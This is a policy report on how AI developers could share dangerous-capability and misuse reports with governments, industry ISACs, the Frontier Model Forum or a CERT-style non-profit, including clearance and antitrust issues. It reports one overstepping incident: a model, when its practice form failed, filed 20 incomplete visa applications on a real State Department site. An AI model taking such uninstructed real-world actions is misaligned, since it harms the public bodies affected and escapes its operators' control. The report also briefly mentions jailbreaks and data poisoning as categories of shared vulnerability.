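The NSA's involvement also brings a conflict of interest. The agency spies on foreign networks partly by using flaws that their owners have not found, so it sometimes has a reason to leave a flaw unpatched. An interagency process weighs whether to disclose such flaws or keep them secret, and the NSA provides its secretariat under a charter that the White House published in 2017. Capability reports could create a similar conflict, because an agency that learns a model is exceptionally good at breaking into networks may want to use that capability as well as warn others about it.

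### The June memorandum and the Super Intelligence Force

National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, directs the intelligence and defence agencies to give national security staff wide access to the leading AI models, with help from the companies that make them. According to the Congressional Research Service, it also directs the secretaries of Defense and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director to help companies secure their data centres and AI technology. This help could include sharing information and testing models together.

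Hersman sees the memorandum as an opportunity. It gives agencies 120 days to build partnerships with companies on threat intelligence, joint testing and staff vetting. But it focuses on cyber threats and provides only for ad hoc partnerships, with no standing body to run them.

In October Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new task force called the Super Intelligence Force, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). (The administration now calls AI "super intelligence".) The appointment puts Clayton in charge of broad discussions about domestic technology and economic policy, as DiMolfetta (2026) observes in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*. CISA, the civilian cyber agency, is absent from the project, according to Geller (2026) in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership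 challenges*.

The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a separate 120-day deadline for its recommendations, according to Ashley Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. They are therefore due in mid-February 2027. The Force also commissioned a report from the President's science and technology council on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control of models. The Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the charter's questions include whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass safeguards.

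The Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately, before its own report was out, and at its first formal meeting it put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, in charge of designing a process for these disclosures (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). A day later NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance with channels for reporting to all three agencies. The guidance covers near-misses as well as "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls.

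Hoefer gives the example of an Anthropic model that was practising on a copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications.

A developer may find that its model could help design a pathogen but have no control incident to report, because the model obeyed every instruction. The guidance and Michael's process could grow to include such findings, but both began as responses to a different kind of incident.

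Clayton seems to want the reporting process to combine policing with candid talks, which is hard to do. In a television interview on 17 October, he said that Americans "want to know the government is the cop on the beat", and that talks between companies and government must be "candid and comprehensive". MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) adds that the Force is considering mandatory reporting.

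The Justice Department has formed its own task force to organise criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. The task force is the department's main contact with Clayton's Force, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Its members include the FBI and the department's National Security Division, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. A company that reports a failure to Clayton's Force therefore has some reason to wonder whether prosecutors will hear of it.

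On 3 December administration officials met six companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord on AI. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Both milestones concern the companies' internal practices.

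The agency-run design now has testers, a patching service and a plan for incident reports, but no single office that people can call when they find a dangerous capability of any kind. Much of it also depends on presidential orders. Representative Lori Trahan has complained that the Force lacks a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Her complaint is fair, given how quickly the reporting rules of Executive Order 14110 disappeared.

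### Hersman's fusion centre

Hersman would start with biological threats, which Order 14409 does not cover, and also give priority to chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. She considers cyber easier because attacks are common and companies already have ways to share unclassified information about them. Demonstrable cases of biological misuse, by contrast, are rare, much of the relevant intelligence is highly classified, and agencies and AI companies have no established channel between them. Meanwhile, models are improving. Hersman cites a 2025 benchmark on which they outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists, though she notes that it measures knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon.

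Her AI Threat Fusion Center would bring together what companies see inside their models and what agencies know about the people trying to misuse them. Information would move through it roughly as follows:

1. A company sends in signs of a threat, such as patterns of suspicious use, high-risk prompts and the model's answers, results of capability tests, evidence of foreign targeting, or a question about whether some piece of research is too dangerous to publish. It holds back identifiable user logs and proprietary information.
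2. Analysts at the centre compare these with intelligence, and may run classified tests on the model.
3. A small core of cleared experts sees the result. For the most sensitive subjects, the centre briefs particular people on a single matter, once.
4. Other company staff receive a version at a lower classification, written below a tear line. The centre also lowers the classification of its products as time passes.
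5. The company uses what it has learned to adjust its safeguards, including the classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests. Agencies use the company's information to respond to the threat.

Suppose several accounts ask a model about the same obscure laboratory step. The company might assume they belong to students with the same assignment. An analyst who knows that a hostile weapons programme is stuck on that step would have reason to suspect the programme. The analyst could explain why to a cleared expert at the company, while the engineers who maintain the filter would need only a short note on what to block. Even that note would reveal to everyone who read it that the government worries about that step.

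The core group with security clearances would be small because clearing private staff is slow and Hersman's design limits clearances to US citizens. She thinks it neither realistic nor appropriate to spread sensitive intelligence widely through companies that employ many foreigners. Some of the centre's staff would come on rotation from companies or agencies. The two sides would share the cost, which might narrow the gap between government and industry pay.

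Hersman also wants legal protection for companies that take part in good faith. Export-control law can make a company liable for sharing a weapons-related finding, and rivals that pool information may appear to be colluding. She suggests having the centre combine anonymised data instead of letting companies exchange it directly.

Her brief plan for shared governance would give both company and government representatives a say, so that information and benefits flow in both directions. It leaves open how much power the companies could have. The executive branch decides who needs to see a classified document, and it is hard to imagine officials putting that to a vote that includes OpenAI or Google. Companies could reasonably share control over priorities, staffing and the handling of their own information. They would also need rules to stop a board member from one developer seeing another's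 test results.

Hersman would separate the centre from foreign intelligence collection and domestic law enforcement, and forbid the use of companies' data for punishment. These restrictions need more precise wording, because the FBI has to know if a company's report reveals somebody trying to make a weapon. A workable rule would let the centre pass on evidence about the suspect but stop a regulator from using the same report to penalise the company for weak safeguards.

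The plan also leaves open which agency would host the centre, and Hersman lists choosing its "primary residence" as a task for the first day. The centre would depend on the intelligence community's facilities, computers and authorities, which points towards the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Her ban on collection makes the NSA a poor host, since collecting foreign signals is one of its main jobs. Giving the NSA the role because it already benchmarks models would remove one of the protections that might persuade companies to join.

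The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, makes a related proposal in its national security playbook for frontier AI. According to Hersman, the playbook would designate a "federal fusion point for AI risk information" and create a reserve corps of pre-vetted experts whom the government could call up as temporary employees. The fusion point sounds like a federal office, possibly an existing one. Designating it would be quicker than negotiating a jointly governed centre and would leave the government clearly responsible, but companies would have less assurance of getting anything back for the information they send. The reserve corps could serve either design, and Hersman suggests using it as one way to staff her centre.

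### The National Counterterrorism Center as a model

Hersman's model is the National Counterterrorism Center, which Congress established in law in 2004 after the September 11 attacks exposed how little the CIA and FBI had told each other. It combines and analyses what the government knows about terrorism, apart from purely domestic terrorism. Many of its staff are on loan from other agencies and bring access to those agencies' files. The law allows it to plan and assign tasks but not to direct operations.

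That division of labour would suit an AI centre, which also has to combine information without taking over the work of responding. However, the counterterrorism centre offers little precedent for involving companies, because it is wholly governmental. Its closest equivalent to Hersman's cleared core is a small team of police officers, firefighters and other local officials who work at the centre and help make its intelligence usable for their colleagues. Unlike companies, these public servants don't compete with one another for customers.

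The counterterrorism centre's record also shows that putting information in one place does not ensure that anyone will connect it. In November 2009 a Nigerian banker told the American embassy in Abuja that he feared his son had fallen in with extremists. On Christmas Day the son, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, tried to blow up an airliner as it approached Detroit. The Senate Intelligence Committee later identified 14 failures across the government, some of them at the centre, whose analysts had not linked the father's warning to other reports available to them. An AI centre would receive far fewer reports than the counterterrorism centre, which should help, but it would need staff clearly responsible for following up fragmentary reports.

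Officials can weaken privacy protections at such a centre without a vote in Congress. Until 2012 the counterterrorism centre generally had to discard information about Americans within 180 days if it found no connection to terrorism. In March 2012 the Attorney General approved guidelines that let it keep some datasets for up to five years. Supporters argued, correctly, that a connection may emerge only later, and an AI centre could make the same argument for keeping suspicious prompts. Hersman's firewalls would therefore be more secure in a statute than in guidelines that officials can rewrite.

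Fusion centres that lack a strong base in law can also disappear. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced plans to fold the work of two smaller centres, one for cyber threats and one for counterproliferation and biosecurity, into other parts of her office.

### Civilian or military: the dispute of 2012 to 2015

Putting the centre in an intelligence agency raises a privacy objection that Congress debated at length in the early 2010s, when companies wanted legal protection for telling the government about cyberattacks. Nearly everyone involved agreed that more sharing would help. Much of the dispute was over which agency should receive the data, because a record of an attack can contain customers' emails, addresses and browsing history.

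In April 2012 the House passed the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act by 248 votes to 168. The bill would have protected companies that gave cyber threat information to any federal agency, including the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department. Supporters of sharing directly with the NSA argued that it had the best technical skills and could see foreign attacks as they developed, while the Department of Homeland Security was new and less capable.

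Civil-liberties groups replied that the bill would let a military spy agency receive Americans' private communications without a warrant. The Obama White House threatened a veto, partly because it thought the bill treated domestic cybersecurity as an intelligence matter. In the Senate, the sponsors of a rival bill rewrote it to send companies' data to civilian bodies. That bill still failed, partly because businesses opposed its security standards.

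The House tried again in April 2013, with an amendment that named Homeland Security and the Justice Department as the places to send information. The White House still threatened a veto, and the Senate did not take up the bill. Two months later, Edward Snowden's disclosures about the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records made it much harder to defend having companies send information directly to the agency.

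The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which became law in December 2015, required the Department of Homeland Security to set up a portal for companies' reports. A company that wanted protection from lawsuits for sharing with the government generally had to use that portal. The President could add a second portal at another agency, but not at the Defense Department or the NSA. Companies also had to remove personal information that they knew was not directly related to a threat.

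This was only a partial victory for the civilian side. The portal had to forward reports automatically to other agencies, including the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, in real time wherever possible. Senator Ron Wyden and other critics thought the privacy rules too weak for that reason. The law also let the government use the data for some purposes besides cybersecurity, such as responding to a threat of death or serious injury, including one from a weapon of mass destruction. In effect, Congress let the intelligence agencies have the information but had a civilian department receive it from companies and apply the privacy rules first.

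### Test results and user data

How far the old privacy objection applies to AI depends on what companies send. Testers write the prompts for a capability report themselves, so the report need not contain anything about the public. A company might worry about sending it to an intelligence agency, but sharing it would do little harm to anyone's privacy.

Much of what Hersman wants companies to send, including high-risk prompts and patterns of suspicious behaviour, describes what users have said or done, even if it doesn't name them. People tell chatbots about their health, work and families, so a prompt alone may identify its author. When an agency receives a prompt, it will often want to know who wrote it. It should need a court order or another legal process to ask, except in emergencies. Otherwise an analyst who became interested in a user could get around the exclusion of identifiable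 logs by asking the company for the user's identity.

Capability reports and misuse reports could go to different places. A civilian office could receive the capability reports and copy them immediately to cleared analysts, as happens with cyber data under the 2015 Act. An intelligence centre could receive the misuse reports, under a statute that limits how long it keeps them and what it may use them for. Companies would have two points of contact, and some findings would belong with both, such as a dangerous capability that a user discovers before the developer does. But the NSA or a fusion centre would still see the test results it needs, and an agency would not gain access to private conversations merely because it is good at judging models.

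The administration's reporting plans are currently closer to the route Congress rejected. Michael, a Defense Department official, is in charge of designing the process by which AI companies report to the government, 11 years after Congress barred his department from running the portal for cyber data. His assignment does not breach the 2015 Act, which concerns technical information about cyber threats and defences.

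## The case for an industry-run or non-profit centre

Private bodies have sorted and passed on computer security warnings since 1988, often with government money or help. For AI, companies in one industry could pay for a centre and share information as members, or a non-profit could take reports from anyone and coordinate the response. Either design would avoid the dispute over whether a civilian or a military department should read companies' reports first.

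### How an ISAC works

In 1998 the Clinton administration urged the owners of critical infrastructure to set up information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), because private companies ran most of the computer systems that foreign attackers might want to disrupt. Banks founded the first in 1999. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* lists water, finance and healthcare among the sectors that now have one. Most are non-profits whose boards come from the member companies. ISACs need no licence, so any group can call itself one.

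Members usually pay an annual fee, which rises with their size and covers a staff of analysts and a secure website. But the Electricity ISAC belongs to the power industry's reliability organisation, which charges utilities for its costs, and the ISAC for state and local governments relied on federal funding until that funding ended in 2025.

Suppose a bank's security team catches an email that installs spyware. The team sends the ISAC the address of the server the spyware contacts, a digital fingerprint of the file, and a short description of how the attack works. An analyst checks the details, removes the bank's name and alerts the other members, who can block the server the same day. The first bank gains little from that alert, but it may later benefit from a warning based on another member's report.

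The bank can also mark its report with a colour from the Traffic Light Protocol, a convention for how far recipients may pass information on. A red report is only for the individuals who received it. Recipients may share an amber report with colleagues and clients who need to know, a green one with other security professionals, and one marked "clear" with anyone. The colours have no legal force of their own, so the system depends on the membership agreement and on members' fear of losing one another's trust. O'Brien and colleagues list the protocol among the options for their government clearinghouse.

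Anonymity would protect AI developers much less than it protects banks. A bank's anonymous report is hard to trace in an ISAC with thousands of members. Only a handful of companies could report that an unreleased model beats expert virologists, and the details of the test might reveal which one did.

Government agencies and ISACs already exchange sensitive intelligence through "trusted processes", according to *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, a commentary from IT-ISAC, the technology industry's centre. Some ISAC employees hold security clearances. Officials and companies also meet in councils for each sector, and until 2025 a federal framework gave the participants some legal protection.

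The Department of Homeland Security dropped that framework and introduced a successor, ANCHOR-CI, in July 2026. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it will initially run for two years. According to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, the new charter omits the liability protections that had made executives willing to discuss incidents in front of competitors and regulators. An AI centre that copied the ISAC model today would therefore have less legal protection in its joint meetings with government than older ISACs had.

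### What a private centre could do sooner

The best argument for a private centre is that part of one already exists. Six leading developers exchange sensitive findings through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they fund. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, told a House subcommittee in June that building on trusted relationships would be faster and more effective than starting new institutions. He has an interest in saying so, but the record supports him on speed. The Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement nine months after O'Brien and colleagues asked Congress for a government clearinghouse, and Congress has still not created one.

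A private centre could open without a statute or an executive order, which O'Brien and colleagues count as an advantage. It would also not need an exemption from the Freedom of Information Act for its own files, because the Act covers federal agencies. Companies care about public disclosure, and Meserole asked Congress to clarify when the public might see information that a developer had volunteered to an agency.

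Hiring would also be easier for a private centre. The think tank CNAS (2025) says that expertise in advanced AI is still concentrated in a handful of companies. A private centre could borrow some of those experts for a few months without waiting for a security clearance, which can take longer than the secondment. It could also use foreign citizens, whom Hersman's fusion centre would exclude from its cleared core. This would be a large practical gain because the AI industry employs so many foreigners. Foreign developers could join on the same terms as American ones, much as banks in dozens of countries belong to the financial ISAC.

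Export-control law complicates this last advantage. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even if both people are in the United States. Most test scores would probably raise no difficulty, but sharing a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon with a foreign colleague might require a licence. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on this as well.

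### The AI-ISAC in Washington's plans

The senators who suggested an AI-focused ISAC in May 2024 wrote only one sentence about it and did not settle who would run it or whether companies would have to take part.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from AI, proposed a much more demanding version, in which developers would have to give the ISAC documentation on the development and deployment of their systems. This could easily include the training methods that O'Brien and colleagues want to keep out of capability reports. It would also make the ISAC more like a regulator that collects filings than a membership organisation.

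President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the National Cyber Director's office to establish an AI-ISAC for sharing "AI-security threat information" across critical infrastructure. Cybersecurity Dive notes that this would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector. AI companies would probably use it to exchange information about threats and brief the government, which could then warn businesses about new kinds of phishing, autonomous malware or flaws in AI models.

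The latest public account of its progress appears to date from 3 February 2026, when Nick Andersen of CISA told reporters that a draft memo was circulating among the agencies. It contained "a couple of different options", and he knew of no launch date. According to Nextgov, officials were looking for a balance between government and industry leadership and did not want to copy what private groups already did. Andersen also hoped to get the design right so that companies would not feel the need to create a parallel group.

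An association of information-sharing bodies had already taken the name AI-ISAC in October 2025, when it announced a parallel centre with headquarters at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. AI-ISAC's press release, *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025), describes the centre as a "globally trusted platform", which is a large claim for an organisation that was just opening. The immediate risk is that a researcher who looks up "AI-ISAC" could send an urgent finding to the wrong place.

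The IT-ISAC thinks the government should drop the plan and use existing centres. It points out that attackers also rely on phishing and customised malware, and nobody has set up an ISAC for each of those. An ISAC's job is to look at all the threats its members face and tell them which matter most, and each sector's own centre knows best how a threat will affect that sector. The IT-ISAC already has dedicated forums on AI threats, ISACs share information with one another through a national council, and the government can already pass on what it knows.

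The IT-ISAC is defending its own role, but its argument is convincing for attacks that use AI. A hospital that receives a fraudulent email needs to block it, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The argument does not apply to capability reports. When a developer finds that its unreleased model could help design a pathogen, no attack has occurred and there is no server to block. The people who need to know include health officials and DNA synthesis companies, whom a technology ISAC has little reason to admit.

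The government's AI-ISAC would have much the same gap, because it covers security threats to infrastructure. It might also cover too many of those threats. An office that handles every AI-written phishing campaign could easily become slow to notice serious reports, as O'Brien and colleagues fear.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum's staff spent about a year working out with the members' experts and lawyers what rivals could safely tell one another. All the members then signed a voluntary agreement, which the Forum announced in March 2025 in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

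The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities.** These are weaknesses in the models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and the poisoning of training data.
- **Threats.** These are attempts to steal or manipulate models, including who might be behind them and how they operate.
- **Capabilities of concern.** These are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and autonomous action.

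The third category is close to what O'Brien and colleagues mean by a dual-use capability, so a company could already send a capability report to its five main competitors through the Forum.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says that recipients may use shared information only for safety and security, which includes testing models, improving safeguards, detecting attackers and preparing for incidents. Suppose Anthropic finds that a way of prompting makes a model far better at virology. OpenAI would be allowed to check its own models for the same effect, but not to use the method to build a better product. This restriction would be hard to enforce, because an engineer who has read about a useful technique cannot unlearn it. The full agreement is not public, as the comment *The Frontier Model Forum exists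 in part to solve exactly this problem* points out, so outsiders cannot tell what happens to a member that breaks it.

The Frontier Model Forum has disclosed some of what its members have shared. Early on, it arranged for researchers at other companies to hear about jailbreaks Anthropic was publishing and OpenAI's reports on malicious users. By February 2026, according to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum had also used the arrangement to develop guidance and test data for handling prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack.

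The best outside evidence is an April 2026 Hindustan Times article, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. It reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", which means training a new model on a more capable model's answers without permission. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. Copying is a safety problem because the copies may lack the original's safeguards, but it also takes customers from the companies.

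All these examples concern outsiders who attack or misuse models, or ways of stopping them. None involves a company telling its rivals that its own new model has become dangerous. The Forum may have handled such reports in confidence, and its members say they have shared information of all three kinds. But the public record shows mainly that competitors will cooperate against a shared threat, which ISACs had demonstrated long before, and it provides little evidence about capability reports.

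The Forum also leaves out companies and researchers that a clearinghouse would need. Elon Musk's xAI has a testing agreement with CAISI but does not belong to the Forum. The small companies and university laboratories that build many biological-design tools are not members either, and the academic testers in the example from O'Brien and colleagues could not file a report there. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier developers first and is exploring how to share it with governments.

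The same testimony shows why that second plan matters. Meserole argued that the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 should have surprised nobody. In early 2025 researchers had predicted that the best score on a software-engineering test would rise from about 60 per cent to 87 per cent within a year. Most leading models reached around 80 per cent and Mythos reached 93, close to the forecast. Yet he conceded that policymakers had known little about the trend. The Forum's members had by then been sharing information under their agreement for more than a year and were very well informed, but the agreement gave them no route for telling the government.

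### Antitrust limits

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a court may treat an exchange of sensitive information as evidence of such an agreement. If three developers told one another that their next models had all crossed a biological danger threshold, and all three then delayed their releases, the delay might protect the public but also look like an agreement to keep products off the market. The companies' lawyers would have to consider both possibilities before the companies shared anything.

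Cybersecurity companies faced a milder version of the problem. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that sharing cyber threat information would not usually raise antitrust concerns. O'Brien and colleagues suggest similar guidance or a limited safe harbour for AI, but they note that the cases differ. A capability test can show competitors how good a company's next product will be, while the address of a criminal's server reveals almost nothing about a bank's business plans.

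The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempted companies from antitrust liability when they exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for a cybersecurity purpose. A jailbreak that attackers use to steal data might qualify. The most worrying reports, such as evidence that a model can guide a novice through growing a virus, almost certainly would not.

Even that exemption could lapse. According to the think tank FDD (2026), Congress has kept the Act in force through short extensions, and CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported on 12 November that it was due to expire in December. CNAS (2026) notes that the administration's voluntary approach to AI threats, including the planned AI-ISAC, relies heavily on the same law. A private centre can open without new legislation, but it may need some to do its most useful work.

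Hersman suggests that the centre combine companies' data so that rivals don't exchange it directly. This would reduce the risk, especially if staff also left out release dates and commercial details. A government clearinghouse faces less of this risk, because a developer that reports to an agency isn't sharing information with its competitors.

### Bad news about a company's own model

An AI company that reports a dangerous capability is disclosing a fault in its own product to a centre that it and its rivals pay for, whereas a bank that reports a fraudulent email is the victim. The company could meet the letter of its agreement and still choose an easy test, describe the result vaguely or delay its report until after the launch. Staff who depend on six companies for their budget would find it awkward to challenge one of them.

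The Forum's brief looks to nuclear energy, among other industries, for lessons. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams inspect members' plants and report in confidence to the companies' executives. Members have a good reason to be frank, since an accident at one plant could ruin them all. But the institute could not always make members act on its findings. Its criticism of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had little effect until 1987, when the federal regulator learned that operators were sleeping on duty and shut the plant.

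The Forum wants to keep voluntary sharing apart from compulsory reporting. It warns in its brief that companies will share less if taking part exposes them to a legal duty to report, and it recommends voluntary channels for near-misses and early warning signs. This is sensible up to a point, but if the law exempted anything a company had mentioned in the Forum, members could share their worst findings there and keep them from the government. Congress could avoid this by making the duty to report depend on the finding itself, whether or not the company had discussed it with rivals.

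The industry may soon have another body of its own. In September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to launch a body by early 2027 that would set safety standards without government oversight. If this body also received capability reports, the same companies would define what counts as dangerous, test for it and fund the body that reads the results.

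### The CERT Coordination Center

A non-profit could be more independent of AI companies than an industry-run centre, and cybersecurity has had an independent non-profit centre since 1988. That year, a self-copying program called the Morris worm disabled a good part of the early internet, and the people trying to stop it had no central place to share information. The Pentagon's research agency responded by funding the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The institute is a federally funded research and development centre, meaning a private organisation runs it under a long-term government contract. The Defense Department sponsors it, and federal rules require it to be objective and free of conflicts of interest.

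Anyone can report a software flaw to the centre and ask it to withhold their name from the software's maker. Staff contact the makers of the affected products and connect them with the person who reported the flaw in VINCE, a private online workspace. The centre normally publishes the flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch is ready, so that a slow company cannot keep it secret. The process already handles some AI-related work. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, the government's Gold Eagle clearinghouse uses VINCE to disclose the flaws it confirms.

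Much of this would suit capability reports. For the biological-design tool, the academic testers could open a case, and staff could invite the developer, then health officials, then a few DNA synthesis companies, without requiring any of them to join or pay. The centre would have to drop the publication deadline. Software makers can usually fix a flaw within weeks, but no one can fix human biology that way, and publishing the finding on day 45 would tell attackers which tool to use. The centre would need another way to press a developer that did nothing, such as telling a regulator.

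The centre is independent of the companies but much less independent of the government. In 2014 researchers at the same institute, funded by the Defense Department, gathered data about people using Tor, a network that hides its users' identities. The FBI obtained some of that data by subpoena and used it to identify a suspect in a drugs case, as a federal judge confirmed in 2016. Choosing a university centre would not protect a developer's reports from law enforcement, because any private body, including the Forum, has to obey a valid subpoena.

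O'Brien and colleagues treat an organisation of this kind as a fallback if the government does not create a clearinghouse. The organisation would take reports from many sources and work with industry and government on the response. They also see a smaller job for a private body even if Congress follows their main recommendation. Companies and agencies need a common vocabulary for capability reports and a shared way of ranking them, based on a method for sorting software flaws by how urgently they need action. O'Brien and colleagues would prefer NIST to lead that work but name the Software Engineering Institute and the Forum as alternatives. The work could begin at once and would be useful wherever the clearinghouse ended up.

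A non-profit clearinghouse could still be overwhelmed by reports. O'Brien and colleagues cite the CyberTipline, which receives reports of child sexual abuse material, as a warning about over-reporting. A private non-profit, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, runs it, and federal law requires online platforms to report to it. In 2023 it received more than 36 million reports, and police forces have struggled to tell which ones might lead them to a child in danger. An AI centre would receive far fewer reports, but vague definitions could cause the same problem on a smaller scale.

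The CyberTipline also shows how a legal duty to report can change a private body's status. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that the constitutional limits on government searches applied when the non-profit that runs the tipline opened a user's email, partly because Congress had given it so many special powers and duties. A private AI clearinghouse that received compulsory reports containing users' conversations could face similar limits.

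## Whether a private body can hold classified information

American companies already hold a lot of classified information. According to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, the government keeps about 984,000 people from industry under continuous vetting, the automated checks that accompany a security clearance. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, three of the Frontier Model Forum's six members, sell cloud computing to the government for classified work. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which houses the CERT Coordination Center, does classified research for the Defense Department.

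A clearinghouse therefore doesn't have to be a government office just because it needs classified information. The rules might still push it into government in practice, if access took too long to get or gave the sponsoring agency so much control that the private body was independent in name only.

### Getting a facility clearance

The rules for industry come in two parts. The Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program (NISP)* (2018) tells agencies how to admit private organisations, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* covers the same process from the contractor's side. Suppose several AI companies set up a non-profit clearinghouse with 15 staff, and it wants to compare capability reports with Top Secret intelligence. It would have to go through these steps:

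1. It finds a sponsor, because no organisation may apply for itself. The sponsor can be an agency or a company that already has a clearance, and it must show that the clearinghouse needs classified information to meet a legitimate government requirement.
2. It submits its paperwork. National Law Review's *Facility Clearances 101* gives the deadline as 20 days after the government accepts the sponsorship. The package includes founding documents, a chart of who owns and controls the organisation, a security agreement, a declaration of foreign interests and a list of senior managers.
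3. Its chief executive, security officer and insider-threat officer get personal clearances. The two officers must be US citizens. In practice the chief executive must be one too, since non-citizens do not qualify for a clearance.
4. Officials examine whether any foreign person, company or government could influence the organisation.
5. Other employees who need access get clearances. The clearinghouse must keep their number to the minimum that its agreement with the government requires.
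6. Officials approve the rooms and computers in which it will keep classified material.

An agency could sponsor the clearinghouse without buying anything from it, because the rules define "contracts or agreements" broadly enough to include a memorandum of understanding. But some agency would have to want the clearinghouse's help. If none did, the companies could not get a clearance by showing that secret intelligence would improve their own work.

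A facility clearance gives an organisation access to classified information but does not allow it to store any. An organisation with a clearance and no approved storage can send its staff to read documents at an agency, but they must leave the documents there. This might be enough for an office that consults intelligence a few times a month. An office that wanted to build a classified catalogue of dangerous models would need approved storage and computers, and alarms connected to a monitoring station. The Code of Federal Regulations requires that station to have enough staff with Secret clearances to monitor every alarmed area. The Director of National Intelligence separately controls access to the most sensitive intelligence.

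Choosing a civilian sponsor would not by itself keep the Defense Department out. Only the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence run their own industrial security programmes. The Defense Department handles industrial security for all other agencies. If Commerce or the health department sponsored the clearinghouse, defence officials would decide whether to clear it and would inspect it afterwards, sometimes without notice. A sponsor in the Energy Department could avoid this. Companies that object to a military department reading their reports might not mind one inspecting security, but they should know about this role before they choose a sponsor.

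### Foreign members and foreign money

To hold classified information, the clearinghouse would have to be organised under American law and located in the United States. It could have foreign members, but they would complicate its application.

The rules treat an organisation as under foreign influence if a foreign interest has the direct or indirect power to affect its management in a way that could expose classified information, even if nobody has used that power. Foreign interests include foreign governments, foreign companies and any individual who is not a US citizen or national. Officials must treat the organisation as ineligible until it has dealt with the influence, except in exceptional cases where an agency accepts the risk for one narrow purpose.

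If a British developer joined the clearinghouse and got one of nine board seats, the closest fit would probably be a security control agreement. The government uses these agreements when a foreign interest has a right to sit on the board but does not control the organisation. The board would need at least one outside director who was a cleared US citizen with no earlier connection to the organisation or the foreign member. A committee of cleared directors and officers would oversee security and report to the government every year.

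Foreign control would be harder to deal with. One remedy, a special security agreement, lets the foreign owner keep a voice on the board. But the government must then determine that access to Top Secret or other specially protected information is consistent with the national interest. The Director of National Intelligence must also agree for the most sensitive intelligence, and the Energy Department for nuclear weapons data. Each has 30 days to answer, or longer if it needs more information.

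Foreign income, as well as foreign votes, can raise concerns about foreign influence. The remedies include cutting that income or spreading it over more sources, so a clearinghouse that relied on fees from foreign developers might have to change its funding.

A neater solution is to have a subsidiary do all the classified work, since the rules then allow officials to exclude the parent organisation from access instead of clearing it. The AI companies could run an ordinary non-profit with foreign members and a small American subsidiary, whose cleared staff would read the parent's reports alongside intelligence and send back unclassified advice. The subsidiary would be a private version of the small cleared core in Hersman's fusion centre. It would still need a sponsor, and officials could refuse the arrangement if they thought the parent had too much influence over it.

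### What the orders of 2010 and 2015 changed

The ordinary route suits defence contractors, which need classified information to do government work, but it works less well for a bank or power company that needs a warning about an attack. Two orders from President Obama made access easier for such companies.

The White House's *Executive Order 13549* (2010) set up a single programme for sharing classified information with state, local, tribal and private bodies. An agency can sponsor a private individual for a clearance even if the person's employer has no classified contract. The clearance is normally capped at Secret, but the agency can go higher if the person has a demonstrated and foreseeable need. All other agencies must accept the clearance, so a specialist sponsored by the Energy Department shouldn't need a second one to discuss classified information with Homeland Security.

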